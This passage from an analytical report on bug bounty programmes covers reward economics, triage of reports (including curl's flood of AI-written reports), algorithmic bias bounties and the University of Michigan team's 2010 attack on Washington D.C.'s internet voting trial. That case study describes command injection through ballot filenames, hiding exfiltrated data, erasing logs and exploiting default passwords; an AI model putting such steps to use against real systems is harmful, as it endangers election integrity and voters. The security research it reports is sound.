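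Raising bounties seems to bring in few extra reports. Sridhar and Ng analysed more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programmes between 2014 and 2020. They estimated that the price elasticity of reports at the median was between 0.1 and 0.2, meaning that valid reports rise by 0.1% to 0.2% when bounties rise by 1%. For a programme that receives the median of four valid reports a month, doubling bounties would therefore be expected to add only about half a report a month.

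Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if companies with small budgets believe that bounties work for them. The estimate also counts reports of trivial and disastrous flaws equally, because the researchers had no measure of severity. They say this probably led them to underestimate the response. HackerOne's programme managers told them that beginners care least about price and the best hunters care most.

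Google's experience supports the managers. In July 2024 the company raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive products, called Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues compared the bugs Google received before and after the increase. The elasticity was 0.21 for all bugs, close to the HackerOne estimate, but 7.2 for Tier 0 bugs. Their figures imply that hunters found six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after.

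The numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the Tier 0 elasticity runs from 2.2 to 32. Google also launched a separate cloud programme during the period, which may have drawn attention. But two other Google programmes that kept their old reward tables saw no similar jump, so the higher rewards probably explain much of the increase.

The number of newcomers each month hardly changed. Existing hunters found more of the valuable bugs, and a small group of very productive newcomers joined them. The share of bugs in the less sensitive Tier 2 products fell by about half. Google had mostly redirected skilled hunters. This suggests that the owner of a decision system should raise rewards for the few effects that would overturn a decision, rather than raise every reward by the same percentage. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2024 partly to avoid the effects of AI tools,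 so the exact elasticities may no longer hold.

The effect of competition from other programmes is less clear. Maillart and colleagues found that existing programmes received fewer reports in months when new ones opened. Sridhar and Ng, whose data included private programmes, found no statistically significant effect. They suggest that private programmes may keep a steadier group of hunters.

### Ways of dividing the money

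Bounty programmes usually pay by severity. In Lido's August 2025 competition on Dual Governance, a critical finding earned between $50,000 and $2 million, a high one $10,000 to $250,000, a medium one $1,000 to $50,000 and a low one $1,000, according to Immunefi. This puts most of the money where it has most effect, judging by the Google evidence. It also means that the wording of each grade can greatly change what a hunter is paid. A hunter who blocked the execution of votes would get at least $50,000 if the judges called it critical and perhaps only $1,000 if they called it medium.

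Lido added a bonus pool of $100,000 for valid reports that nobody had already made. The bonus for each finding depended on its severity and could be $50,000 for critical, $10,000 for high, $2,000 for medium and $1,000 for low. Lido paid the most severe findings first, and if the pool couldn't cover every finding at one severity level, it split what was left equally among them.

If hunters made one critical finding and nothing else, Lido would pay a $50,000 bonus and keep the other $50,000 of the pool. Two critical findings would use up the pool, leaving nothing for lower-grade findings. Four would earn $25,000 each. If hunters made one critical finding and seven high ones, the critical finding would earn $50,000 and the high ones about $7,100 each.

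The pool limits only the bonuses. Four critical findings would also earn at least $50,000 each in ordinary rewards, so Lido's bill would be at least $300,000. The pool also makes hunters' earnings less certain, because a high-severity finding might earn a $10,000 bonus or none, depending on what others found. Lido kept any unawarded bonus money, so hunters who suspected that the code was sound had little reason to enter. An organiser can instead promise to pay out the whole pool, but may then spend it on trivial findings.

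First-finder prizes encourage people to report quickly, but everyone else who found the flaw gets nothing. The organiser could instead divide the reward equally among all of them. Each hunter's average payment would stay the same, because the same reward goes to the same group, but payments would vary less. However, a hunter could then report the flaw from several accounts and collect several shares, much as a donor can exploit quadratic funding. A first-finder prize avoids this problem. Swiss Post reduces competition between hunters in another way, by letting a hunter add up to five collaborators to a report and choose how to split the reward. Two people who each have half of an exploit can then combine them without arguing about who was first.

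Organisers can also vary rewards over time. Maillart and colleagues recommend raising them temporarily at launch or after a major update, when there are more bugs to find. They also describe an auction in which the reward starts low and rises until somebody reports a bug. The rise compensates hunters for harder searches, but it can also pay them to wait. If the reward is $10,000 and rises by $500 a week, a hunter who has already found the flaw gains on average by waiting another week if the chance that somebody else reports it during that week is below about 5%.

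Paying for partial results reduces the hunter's risk. Suppose the hunter with a $4,000 search cost has a 5% chance of finding a complete exploit and a further 15% chance of finding a partial one that earns half the reward. She now needs a full reward of $32,000 instead of $80,000, since 0.05 × $32,000 + 0.15 × $16,000 is $4,000. The organiser spends the same amount on average, but more of it goes on incomplete findings. This trade is sensible for a complicated voting system, where a hunter may discover one step of an attack and somebody else may supply the next.

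### When a bounty pays its owner

A programme can attract good reports and still cost more than it saves. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, the model published in Management Science, treats the owner and the hackers as rivals looking for a single flaw. Each one's chance of finding it first is

own effort / (everyone's effort + d)

where d measures how hard the flaw is to find. Hackers also differ in how much they could gain by misusing the flaw. A hacker reports it if the reward is at least as large as that gain.

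The reward divides hackers into three groups. Some would never have attacked and start looking for flaws only because of the bounty. Others would have attacked but now prefer the reward, and the rest can still gain more by attacking. In the model, a bounty benefits the owner if the owner is bad enough at finding flaws compared with the hackers, or if enough would-be attackers choose the reward instead.

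A reward high enough to stop a hacker from selling a flaw can cost more than the damage it prevents, because the owner must pay the same reward to harmless hunters who would have accepted less. Suppose one hacker would sell a flaw for just under $30,000, causing $200,000 of damage, while ten harmless hunters would each report a different flaw for $5,000. With a $5,000 reward, the owner pays $50,000 in bounties and suffers $200,000 in damage, for a total of $250,000. A $30,000 reward prevents the damage but costs $330,000 in bounties. With only five harmless hunters, the higher reward would be cheaper, at $180,000 against $225,000.

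This helps explain why an owner might underpay even when the dangerous hacker's price is far below the damage. As more harmless hunters join, the best reward in the model can rise, fall or drop to zero, depending on the circumstances. One remedy is to pay different rates for different work. Apple paid at most half the maximum reward for reports with only a basic proof of concept, which made its top rate less attractive to casual hunters. An organiser who wants to encourage partial results has to accept some of this extra cost.

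In the model, adding harmless hunters improves security even when it makes the programme less profitable, so an election authority might reasonably accept a poor financial return.

A safe harbour can also reduce the owner's benefit if attackers can use it as cover. The paper recommends giving hunters legal protection only if they identify themselves during tests. Amazon, for example, asks them to create accounts and include the account details in their traffic.

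In *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-Effective?* (Information Systems Research, 2025), Zhang, Demirezen and Kumar reach a similar conclusion about crowds. In their model, having more hunters, or better ones, does not necessarily raise the best bounty or lower the total cost. They also consider what happens after a discovery, when the owner has to repair the flaw and word of it may leak. The best bounty tends to be lower when the system is harder to repair. This matters for organisations that can change their contracts only after a vote and an enforced delay, because each report leaves them with a known flaw that they can't yet fix.

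Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, are more optimistic. They model a race between hunters and attackers to find the same severe bugs, in which a higher bounty helps the hunters win. They find that a programme with the best choice of rewards is more profitable than having no programme. But if the two sides look for different flaws, paying hunters does less to stop attackers. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, extend this model and cite data from the research organisation RAND showing that two parties found the same flaw under 1% of the time within 90 days and about 40% of the time over 14 years.

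In *An economic analysis of third-party software reliability improvement*, Zhou, Ma and Feng (2023) model a platform that offers bounties on software written by another company. They find that under some conditions the bounties can make the software less reliable overall. These models all depend on quantities that an organiser can't observe, such as what an attacker would gain, so they are more useful for spotting how a bounty might fail than for calculating a reward.

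### What organisers advertise and what they pay

The maximum reward is a poor guide to what a hunter can expect:

| Programme | Highest advertised reward | Average payment | Average as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lido, standing bounty | $2,000,000 | about $9,200 | 0.5% |
| Swiss Post, e-voting | €230,000 | €2,087 | 0.9% |
| Google, after July 2024 | $101,010 | $4,175 | 4% |

Lido's *Bug Bounty Program with Immunefi* records 43 paid reports between May 2021 and August 2026. The payments total just over $395,000, about a fifth of the maximum for one report. Swiss Post's largest payment was €40,000. The median bounty across the HackerOne programmes that Sridhar and Ng studied was $367.

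A hunter who used Lido's average in the first formula would need about a 43% chance of payment to justify $4,000 of work. That estimate would be too pessimistic if she were looking only for critical flaws, because the average includes payments for minor ones. She needs to know what the organiser has paid at each severity and how often it has downgraded reports. Few organisers publish this, although it would take little effort and would help hunters judge the offer.

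The gap may exist because nobody has found a flaw serious enough for the top reward, though such a flaw could still exist. The organiser may also grade reports harshly, or the right people may not have looked. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises these possibilities about OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. At the time of the post, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. According to the post, robust systems are the most likely explanation, but OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or why.

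Lido's contributors have sometimes made discretionary payments for out-of-scope reports that raised valuable security considerations. This is a good way to reward someone who finds an unformalised strategy, but hunters can't count on these payments when they decide whether to search.

### Rewards that backfire

A hunter who expects a better offer may keep a flaw secret, as Charlie Miller did between hacking contests. Lido's bonus pool gave hunters a reason to wait, because reports sent through its standing programme could not earn a bonus. Anyone who found a critical flaw shortly before the competition opened could gain up to $50,000 by holding the report until then.

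The risk that somebody else will report first is supposed to stop hunters from withholding flaws. The RAND figures suggest that this risk is often small over a few weeks, although it is probably higher during a busy competition or when many hunters use the same AI tools. Swiss Post requires hunters to report flaws as soon as possible, but it can rarely tell when somebody found one. Offering temporary bonuses only for new code is more reliable, since nobody can have been saving up flaws in it. OpenAI's short campaigns on newly launched features have this advantage. Lido could also have paid the bonus for eligible reports sent in the weeks before its competition.

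Planted flaws are harder to detect. A programmer who adds a flaw and tells a friend where to find it makes searching almost unnecessary and has a very good chance of payment. A $2 million reward could be worth many years of her salary. Organisers should have a second person review every change to the code and should check who introduced a flaw before paying a large reward for it. They can also ask for proof of identity only for rewards above a certain amount, so that hunters with smaller findings can stay anonymous.

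Hunters can also split one flaw into several reports, and shared pools make this more tempting. Suppose two hunters each have one critical finding in Lido's competition, so each receives a $50,000 bonus. If one persuades the judges that hers is two findings, the pool splits three ways. She gets about $66,700 and the other hunter gets about $33,300.

Swiss Post reserves the right to pay for only one report when a single fix would resolve several flaws in shared code. This removes most of the gain from splitting one mistake into several reports, but it makes the reward depend partly on how the engineers write the fix. If they replace a whole module, they may repair three unrelated mistakes at once. The organiser should therefore count the underlying mistakes rather than the fixes, and explain its count to the hunter. It could also pay extra for a report that lists every place where a mistake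 occurs, so that the hunter has no reason to hold some back for later reports.

Rewards also attract spam when reports are cheap to produce. If an AI tool can write a plausible report for a few cents, even a 0.1% chance of a $5,000 reward makes it worth sending, because the average return is $5. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. The platform Cantina now asks for a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam and returns if the hunter made an honest mistake. A $50 deposit would make sending spam for an average return of $5 unprofitable.

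Deposits and similar rules can also put off good hunters, and they don't apply to attackers. Oyama and colleagues calculate an example in which stricter rules reduce the number of expert hunters from about 26 to nine. The stricter rules hurt the owner if reports are cheap to process, because attackers find more flaws before hunters do, and help the owner if reports are expensive to process. Owners with the most to lose from an attack are the most likely to be hurt by the rules. Each remaining hunter succeeds more often, so the platform's statistics can improve while the owner's protection gets worse. The model contains no junk reports, however, so it leaves out the main benefit of such rules.

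Finally, a hunter may sell the flaw to somebody else. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about two fewer valid reports a month than companies in their comparison group. Hunters could be selling flaws in financial companies' systems to criminals, but these companies may also have better security. Wang and colleagues say that exploit brokers, who buy flaws for resale, tend to offer far more than bounty programmes but want only a narrow range of flaws.

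An organiser usually can't match what a thief could take from a large treasury, but many hunters will accept less money to avoid committing a crime. Maillart and colleagues recommend making legal sales quick and predictable, which an organiser can do by deciding promptly and sticking to its published rewards. Uber once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, although the highest reward it advertised was $10,000. Such a payment shows other hunters that a threat can earn ten times as much as a report. An organiser that values a flaw at $100,000 should offer that amount to people who report it honestly.

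## Judging reports and repairing the system

The organiser first triages incoming reports, sorting them into valid, duplicate, out of scope and invalid. The organiser then grades each valid finding, pays for it, repairs the flaw, tests the repair and publishes the result.

### From arrival to closure

The hunter first needs to know that somebody has read the report. YesWeHack, the company that hosts Swiss Post's e-voting programme, sorts reports before Swiss Post's own specialists analyse them (Swiss Post, 2024). Hunters get a first response in less than a day, according to Swiss Post's programme page. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* promises a reply confirming that a human has seen the report, and an explanation if the team rejects it. Hunters who hear nothing may send the report again by another route or publish it, so repeated messages about one flaw are an early sign of trouble.

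The team then runs the proof of concept on its own copy of the system. A sound exploit can fail there because the team has a different version or configuration. A triager may also lack the skill to follow it, especially if it attacks a ballot's cryptography. If the team often rejects reports and then accepts them after the hunter explains again, specialists should start checking the rejections.

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, has written about receiving bug reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. He asks for a short explanation in the hunter's own words, a script that triggers the flaw, the affected versions and, if possible, a patch. He thinks a hunter who can't explain the problem in a few sentences doesn't yet understand it.

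The team then checks for duplicates. Two reports can describe different effects of one mistake, and a team that misses this pays twice. When the team rejects a report as a duplicate, the hunter can't tell whether the earlier report exists. Organisers can reassure her by giving her the earlier report's number and date at once, and showing her the report after the repair.

Severity causes more arguments because it usually sets the reward. LWN, a news site about Linux, quotes the complaint that "every report is labeled critical". Organisers can also grade findings too low. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) lists five accepted findings, all graded low. Two of them could potentially let a hunter write files outside the intended folder through a service that checks PDF files. Swiss Post considered an attack highly impractical because the service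 runs offline and no one may operate it alone. That is reasonable, but the grade then depends on staff following the procedure, and somebody has to check that they do.

An outside referee can help when a hunter and a team can't agree. In December 2025 the curl team fixed an error in how the software checked a website's identity, but refused to list it in the CVE catalogue, a public register of software vulnerabilities, because an attack would have needed a series of very unlikely conditions and every entry creates work for security teams around the world. The hunter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles these disputes. Stenberg reports that MITRE asked the curl team for its reasons three times between February and June 2026 before agreeing with its decision.

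Programmes should pay once they confirm a flaw rather than wait for the repair, which can take months. Swiss Post (2024) says it also pays people who initially report a flaw by encrypted email or on its public code site, if they later enter the report on the bounty platform. Frequent questions about payment amounts suggest that a programme's severity grades are too vague.

Even an urgent repair takes time. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six, but the repaired version came out a month after the report. The number to watch is how long confirmed flaws have gone unfixed.

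The team should then ask the hunter to attack the repaired version and add the exploit to its permanent tests. A repair may stop the demonstrated attack but still allow a similar one. When curl announces a batch of repairs, people with AI tools immediately search for omissions in them and for the same mistakes elsewhere. An organiser can also pay for this kind of search, as Lido considered doing for Dual Governance after the July 2025 report.

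The last step is publication. The curl team publishes every report it has dealt with, including the wrong ones. It moved its reports to the code-hosting site GitHub in early 2026 but soon moved them back to HackerOne, partly because GitHub had no way to publish a report marked as invalid, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026). GitHub also emailed the full text of new reports, which could have leaked them. Lido's *Security Disclosures* (2026) lists six bounty entries since 2021, one covering a batch of reports, but no rejections.

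### How many reports survive

Swiss Post publishes enough to show how its triage has changed. The table adds its private programme and its updates of 31 March, 22 September and 31 December 2023 to the September 2025 update. The last column excludes reports still under review.

| Period | Reports | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private programme (nine months) | 39 | 9 | 27 | 25% |
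| January to March 2023 | 22 | 13 | 6 | 68% |
| July to 22 September 2023 | 19 | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 23 September to December 2023 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 62% |
| July to September 2025 | 103 | 5 | 84 | 6% |

In the last quarter of 2023 Swiss Post also accepted three reports as "informative", meaning useful but minor. Including them makes that quarter's acceptance rate 85%. Organisers who publish an acceptance rate should therefore explain which reports they count.

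In early 2023 Swiss Post judged about three reports for every two it accepted. By the summer of 2025 it judged about 18 for every one it accepted. Between those two quarters, total rewards fell from €23,500 to €4,500, and accepted reports about the cryptography fell from two to none.

Hunters may already have found the easier flaws, or more hunters may be sending worthless reports. Swiss Post says only that all 84 rejected reports either could not be reproduced or did not identify a vulnerability. Separate counts would be more useful. A rise in reports that could not be reproduced suggests careless reporting or poor triage, while a rise in reports that did not identify a vulnerability suggests that hunters and organisers disagree about what counts as one.

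A programme can be worthwhile even if it accepts few reports. Swiss Post confirmed six of 85 reports in July 2026 and paid about 38,000 francs for them, compared with €500 the year before, according to Swiss Post (2026). One of the six was graded high severity. Exploiting it could have taken the voting server offline without endangering the votes already cast, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).

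### AI-written reports

The curl team used to confirm more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, according to Stenberg. Many of the unconfirmed reports were "slop", plausible AI-written text about flaws that did not exist.

The team tried several remedies before it stopped paying rewards. It asked hunters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but did not end the problem, LWN reports.

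The curl team stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and the number of reports dropped sharply in February. After the team returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, reports came in at about twice the 2025 rate. Most were now accurate, and the confirmed share rose to 15% or 16%, according to posts collected with daniel.haxx.se's *curl summer of bliss* (2026).

This increased the workload. In 2025, fewer than five of every 100 reports were real. In spring 2026, about 200 reports would have arrived in the time it took to receive 100 in 2025, and about 30 of them would have been real. A false report takes time to disprove, but for a real one the team has to write a patch, find out which version introduced the flaw and write a public advisory.

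Ending the bounty probably explains little of the improvement, because maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Better AI models are a more likely cause. The doubling in volume also shows that many people will report flaws in curl without being paid, though a less famous project might not attract them.

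In July 2026 the exhausted team accepted no reports. The maintainers enjoyed the month and no emergency came to light, although Stenberg concedes it was too early to rule out harm. An organiser whose system counts votes or holds money could hardly stop accepting reports for a month. Since 26 October the team has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that volunteers can help assess and repair them, although this also lets attackers see the flaws earlier.

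Other organisers have cut back. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid more than $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software since 2012. The fund had spent 80% of its money on discoveries and 20% on repairs, and HackerOne said that AI had upset the balance between them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js lost its funding as a result and paused its own bounty programme, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Google stopped accepting AI-generated reports in March, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).

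A ban like Google's is hard to enforce and would now exclude many good reports. HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and about a quarter were valid, according to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*. Stenberg writes that all the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI.

Requiring a proof of concept also filters out fewer reports than it used to. AI tools can now produce one after "a prompt or two", so the requirement removes invented flaws but lets through real ones that hardly matter. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The curl team agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so the suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner had found real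 flaws in 41 of the 45 cases, but the curl team had to work out which of them mattered.

### Disputes over intended behaviour

Hunters and organisers often agree about what a system does and disagree about whether it should. lazybonejc, in *My Bug Bounty Journey* (2025), describes five findings about Lido's Dual Governance and its escrow contract, none of which earned a reward. This is only the hunter's side, but it gives Lido's reason for each rejection:

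| Finding | Lido's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| Someone who controls governance could change a setting and freeze all funds in the escrow during a rage quit | It requires compromised governance, which was out of scope |
| An attacker could use a tiny rounding error to close the withdrawal queue early and trap part of another user's funds | The rounding error was known and accepted |
| An attacker could withdraw an asset that the escrow still counted as its own | Accounting elsewhere in the contract prevents the loss |
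| An attacker could keep resetting the timer on a victim's locked assets, delaying withdrawal | The attack costs fees and earns nothing, so the risk is acceptable |
| A calculation discards small remainders | This loss of precision is intended |

The third rejection is the easiest to defend, because anyone can run the code and see whether the loss occurs. The second is weaker, because Lido had accepted a harmless-looking rounding error and the hunter reported a way to do something worse with it. A list of known issues should state the worst effect the organiser accepts for each issue, and a report that demonstrates a worse effect should count as new.

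The fourth depends on the programme's rules. Lido's August 2025 rules rewarded both temporary freezes and unprofitable griefing, so the lack of profit would have been a poor reason to refuse payment.

The first finding matters most for a governance system because the attack starts with the kind of harmful governance that Dual Governance should guard against. Lido could reply that stETH holders could delay a vote to change the setting and leave in time. That would be a good answer if it covered every way of changing the setting, but excluding compromised governance altogether means that nobody has to check whether it does.

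These disputes are harder for governance rules than for ordinary code. The curl team can usually check a report against the documentation, and it rejects many because the behaviour is described there. A governance bounty tests the published rules themselves. Suppose a large investor locks just over 10% of all stETH to delay a vote she dislikes, then does it again for the next one. The contracts work as written. Supporters of the votes will call this obstruction, while other stETH holders may call it the protection they were promised.

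The repair is also political. Fixing a memory error harms no honest user, but raising the 10% threshold would shift power from stETH holders to LDO holders. Whoever judges the report may well belong to one of these groups, and there is no equivalent of MITRE to hear an appeal.

An organiser can avoid some of this by stating, before any reports arrive, what each property guarantees to a particular group. For example, it could promise that anyone who asks to withdraw before a vote takes effect will get their ether back within a fixed number of days, whatever LDO holders decide. A hunter can test that promise without asking what the designers intended. If the organiser rejects a report because no promise covers the behaviour, it should publish the report and explain who gains and who loses under the current rule.

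### A bounty that judges and repairs automatically

If an organiser can measure the harm, it can leave the judging to a program. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, do this for models that make predictions about people, such as whether a person has a job. Twitter's 2021 bias contest used human judges and written entries. In the algorithmic version, a hunter submits two small programs. One is a group g, which picks out the people on whom the current model f does badly, and the other is a model h that does better on them. The algorithm accepts the pair if

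(share of people in g) × (drop in error on g) ≥ ε

where ε is the smallest improvement worth accepting. Suppose g contains 10% of people and h cuts their error rate from 30% to 20%. The product is 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.01, so the algorithm accepts the pair if ε is 0.01 or less. From then on it uses h for members of g and the old model for everyone else.

Predictions outside the group don't change, so the overall error rate falls by exactly the product, here one percentage point. Every accepted report lowers the error by at least ε, and error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm can accept at most 1/ε reports, or 100 in this example. If the model starts with an error rate of 28%, the limit is 28.

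Paying by improvement also limits the total payout. If the organiser pays $10,000 for each percentage point of improvement, it can never pay more than $280,000 for a model with a 28% error rate. Hunters gain nothing by splitting a report, because the parts add up to the same improvement.

Each half of the submission prevents a different kind of bad report. If hunters only had to send examples of mistakes, they could pick a few unlucky cases that reveal no general problem. If they only had to name a group, they could report people whose outcomes nobody can predict, just as an image recognition model will always do badly on blurry pictures. By supplying h, the hunter proves that a better prediction is possible.

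The process ends when the model is close to the best possible for the available data, or when nobody can find a further improvement. Groups may still have different error rates, because the aim is to do as well as possible for each group rather than equally well for all.

The threshold is harder for small groups to meet. With ε at 0.01, a group that makes up 2% of the population qualifies only if its error rate falls by at least 50 percentage points, and a group that makes up less than 1% can never qualify. An organiser who wants to protect small minorities needs a much lower ε, which allows more rounds and requires more test data.

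### When one repair undoes another

Groups can overlap, so a later repair may harm people whom an earlier one helped. Suppose the algorithm has already improved the model for women, who are half the population, and their error rate is now 20%. A hunter then submits a model for people under 25, who are a fifth of the population and half of whom are women. It cuts the error rate for young men from 40% to 10% but raises it for young women from 15% to 25%. The rate for all young people falls from 27.5% to 17.5%, which is a gain of 0.02 when weighted by their share of the population, and the algorithm accepts the model. But the error rate for all women has risen from 20% to 22%.

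After each acceptance, the algorithm therefore tries every earlier version of the model on every group it has already accepted. Here the previous version does better for women by two percentage points, and 0.5 × 0.02 is 0.01, just enough to qualify. The algorithm adds a rule that sends all women back to the previous version, so they lose nothing, while young men keep the benefit of the new model. These extra repairs count towards the limit on accepted reports, so the process still ends.

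The protection is approximate, because an earlier group's error rate can still rise above its best level by up to ε divided by the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, with ε at 0.01, the limit is 20 percentage points.

The order in which hunters report also affects the final model. Globus-Harris and colleagues introduced the same demographic groups in two orders, using employment data from New York. The two final models differed by 0.04 percentage points in overall error, but by 6.5 points in error for Black people. The researchers describe the results as quite similar, which is true of the overall error but not of the error for Black people.

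### Reusing the test data

The algorithm measures improvements on test data that hunters can't see. If it uses the same data thousands of times, some submissions will pass by luck, and hunters can learn from the results what suits that data. The model's test scores then improve without the model getting better on other data.

The main protection is to reveal very little. Hunters learn only whether the algorithm accepted a submission, and it accepts few. To allow for sampling error, the working version accepts a measured gain of ¾ε and guarantees, with high probability, that the true gain is at least ½ε. It therefore makes at most 2/ε acceptances. This keeps the number of possible histories of answers small enough to guard against lucky successes in all of them. The amount of test data needed is

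n ≥ 65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

where U is the number of submissions and δ is the chance of any wrong decision that the organiser will tolerate. Because of the logarithm, more submissions cost little. Going from 10,000 to a million raises n by about 36% if δ is 5%. But ε is cubed. With 10,000 submissions and ε at 0.01, the formula asks for about 840 million test records. A refinement mentioned in the paper would cut this roughly tenfold, which is still far more than most organisers have. These are worst-case figures, and a real contest may work well with much less data, but it can't then claim the guarantee.

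The algorithm also can't find a bias against people who are missing from the data, or one that only a new kind of information would reveal. It treats the recorded outcomes as correct, and it assumes that people don't change their behaviour to get a better prediction, though loan applicants have an obvious reason to do so.

Automatic repair helps with one common complaint about bias bounties. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) notes that companies have little incentive to use the feedback and have a conflict of interest when they run the programme themselves. A company that commits to the repair algorithm can't accept a report and then ignore it, although it still chooses the data and the threshold.

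### Trials with students

In spring 2022, 83 students in 36 teams tried a simplified version without the protection for test data. One of the best teams cut its model's error rate from 27.96% to 16.68% in 15 steps. The first two steps, which covered men and women, produced 97% of the improvement. Together these groups include everyone in the data, so the improvement mostly shows that the starting model was poor.

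The other 13 steps are closer to what a bias bounty is for. One cut the error rate from 22.6% to 14.5% for people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business. This group made up only 0.2% of the population, so its share multiplied by the drop in its error rate was about 0.0002. With ε at 0.01, the algorithm would have rejected all 13 steps.

*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial in 2023, in which 139 students in 45 teams worked on a shared model that predicted people's incomes. They had just over a month and earned course marks instead of money. The teams submitted 6,914 pairs, of which about 20, from 11 teams, were accepted into the shared model. Each later update meant for the whole population triggered repairs for earlier groups, so the repair step was needed in practice.

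The final shared model's squared error was about 0.01% lower than that of the best team's own model. This is weak evidence that combining the teams' work helped, because the course staff had given the shared model a much better starting point. Updates that students designed by hand succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 13.6% for automated ones. AI tools have improved so much since 2023 that automated updates might now succeed more often than those designed by hand.

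One team automated its search and sent 3,137 of the submissions. Nobody had to read them, but the checking program had to test each one, so it fell behind and other teams waited in a long queue. Globus-Harris and colleagues recommend a daily limit for each team, which would also reduce overfitting to the test data. They also suggest raising the reward for each unit of improvement as the contest goes on, since one team made the first seven accepted updates and later gains were much harder to find. An organiser who does this would need a separate cap on total payments, because the original cap depends on a constant rate.

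## What exploits of voting and governance systems have shown

Washington, D.C., Swiss Post and Lido each published the code of a decision system and let outsiders look for flaws in it. All three had taken precautions against attack, but outsiders found a serious flaw in each system.

### Washington, D.C., 2010

In 2010 the Board of Elections and Ethics in Washington, D.C. planned to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website in that November's general election. It first held a mock election and invited the public to attack the system. A team of four from the University of Michigan had almost complete control of the election server within 48 hours of its going live, as they describe in *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012).

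Each eligible voter received a letter with an ID number and a 16-character PIN. She used these to log in, downloaded her ballot as a PDF, filled it in and uploaded it. The server then encrypted the ballot with a public key, which can lock a file but not unlock it. Officials kept the matching private key offline. After the election they would move the ballots to a computer with no network connection, decrypt and print them, and count them alongside the postal ballots.

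The designers had clearly considered that someone might steal the stored ballots or break in over the network. Firewalls stopped the servers from opening connections to the outside, and an intrusion detection system monitored incoming traffic. But the designers assumed that the name of an uploaded ballot file could not be used in an attack.

The Michigan team found the flaw after a few hours of reading the published code. To encrypt a ballot, the server built a command that included the last part of the uploaded file's name. The code put this text in double quotes, but the server's command interpreter runs instructions it finds inside double quotes. Anyone could therefore make the server run an instruction by putting it in the name of an uploaded ballot, which single quotes would have prevented.

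The firewall stopped the team from sending data out of the server directly, so they saved it in the website's public images folder and downloaded it as they would a picture.

With this access, the team copied the public key, encrypted a ballot of its own choosing and replaced every stored ballot with it. Encryption made the stored ballots hard to read but did not stop anyone from replacing them. The team also altered the program to replace every later ballot as it arrived.

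Ballot secrecy failed for a different reason. The software left an unencrypted copy of each uploaded ballot in a temporary folder, and the server's logs showed who had logged in and when. The team could work out how almost everybody had voted by comparing the two.

The same folder held a 937-page file of the letters to the real voters, including their PINs. Real voting was due to start within days, and the city could not have posted new PINs in time. An attacker who copied the file could have voted in the real election as any of these people.

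The team noticed other possible attacks that it didn't need to use. The server accepted ballot files with several pages, so if officials printed the files automatically, one voter might get several ballots into the count. The program also numbered voters in sequence and protected their login sessions with a default key from the published code. Someone who knew this could have submitted a ballot for every voter.

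### Why nobody noticed

The Michigan team got in through the coding error and was able to stay because the city's monitoring missed the attack. The intrusion detection system sat in front of the web server, where the traffic was still encrypted, and nobody had set it up to decrypt that traffic. The team also removed its own entries from the server's logs.

To find out whether officials would notice, the team changed the page that thanked people for voting so that it played the University of Michigan's fight song. Officials took the servers down about 36 hours later. They had found out when someone emailed a mailing list they followed to ask what tune the site played "for successful voters". They later told the team that they had needed several days to find the altered code, by comparing the server's disk with an earlier copy.

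The team had meanwhile also broken in through a device that managed the network equipment and still had the default password from its manual. They used it to record administrators' passwords as they were typed, and at the end of the trial they locked the administrators out of their own routers and switches. Officials said this equipment was never part of the trial and was only in the same building. But the city intended to use it in the network that would carry real votes, so excluding it from the scope would have hidden a real danger.

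Two webcams in the server room had no password. The team used them to check whether anyone had noticed the attack, and saw the staff become agitated when they discovered it.

The city's response was poor in other ways. It ended the trial five days early and blamed "usability issues", although it then dropped its plan to accept ballots online in November. Its later report blamed a new version of an outside component for failing to check file names. Wolchok and colleagues disagree. The component's makers had fixed a similar error months earlier, but the city's program appears to have used its own cut-down copy of the faulty code. If Wolchok and colleagues are right, installing the newest version would not have helped.

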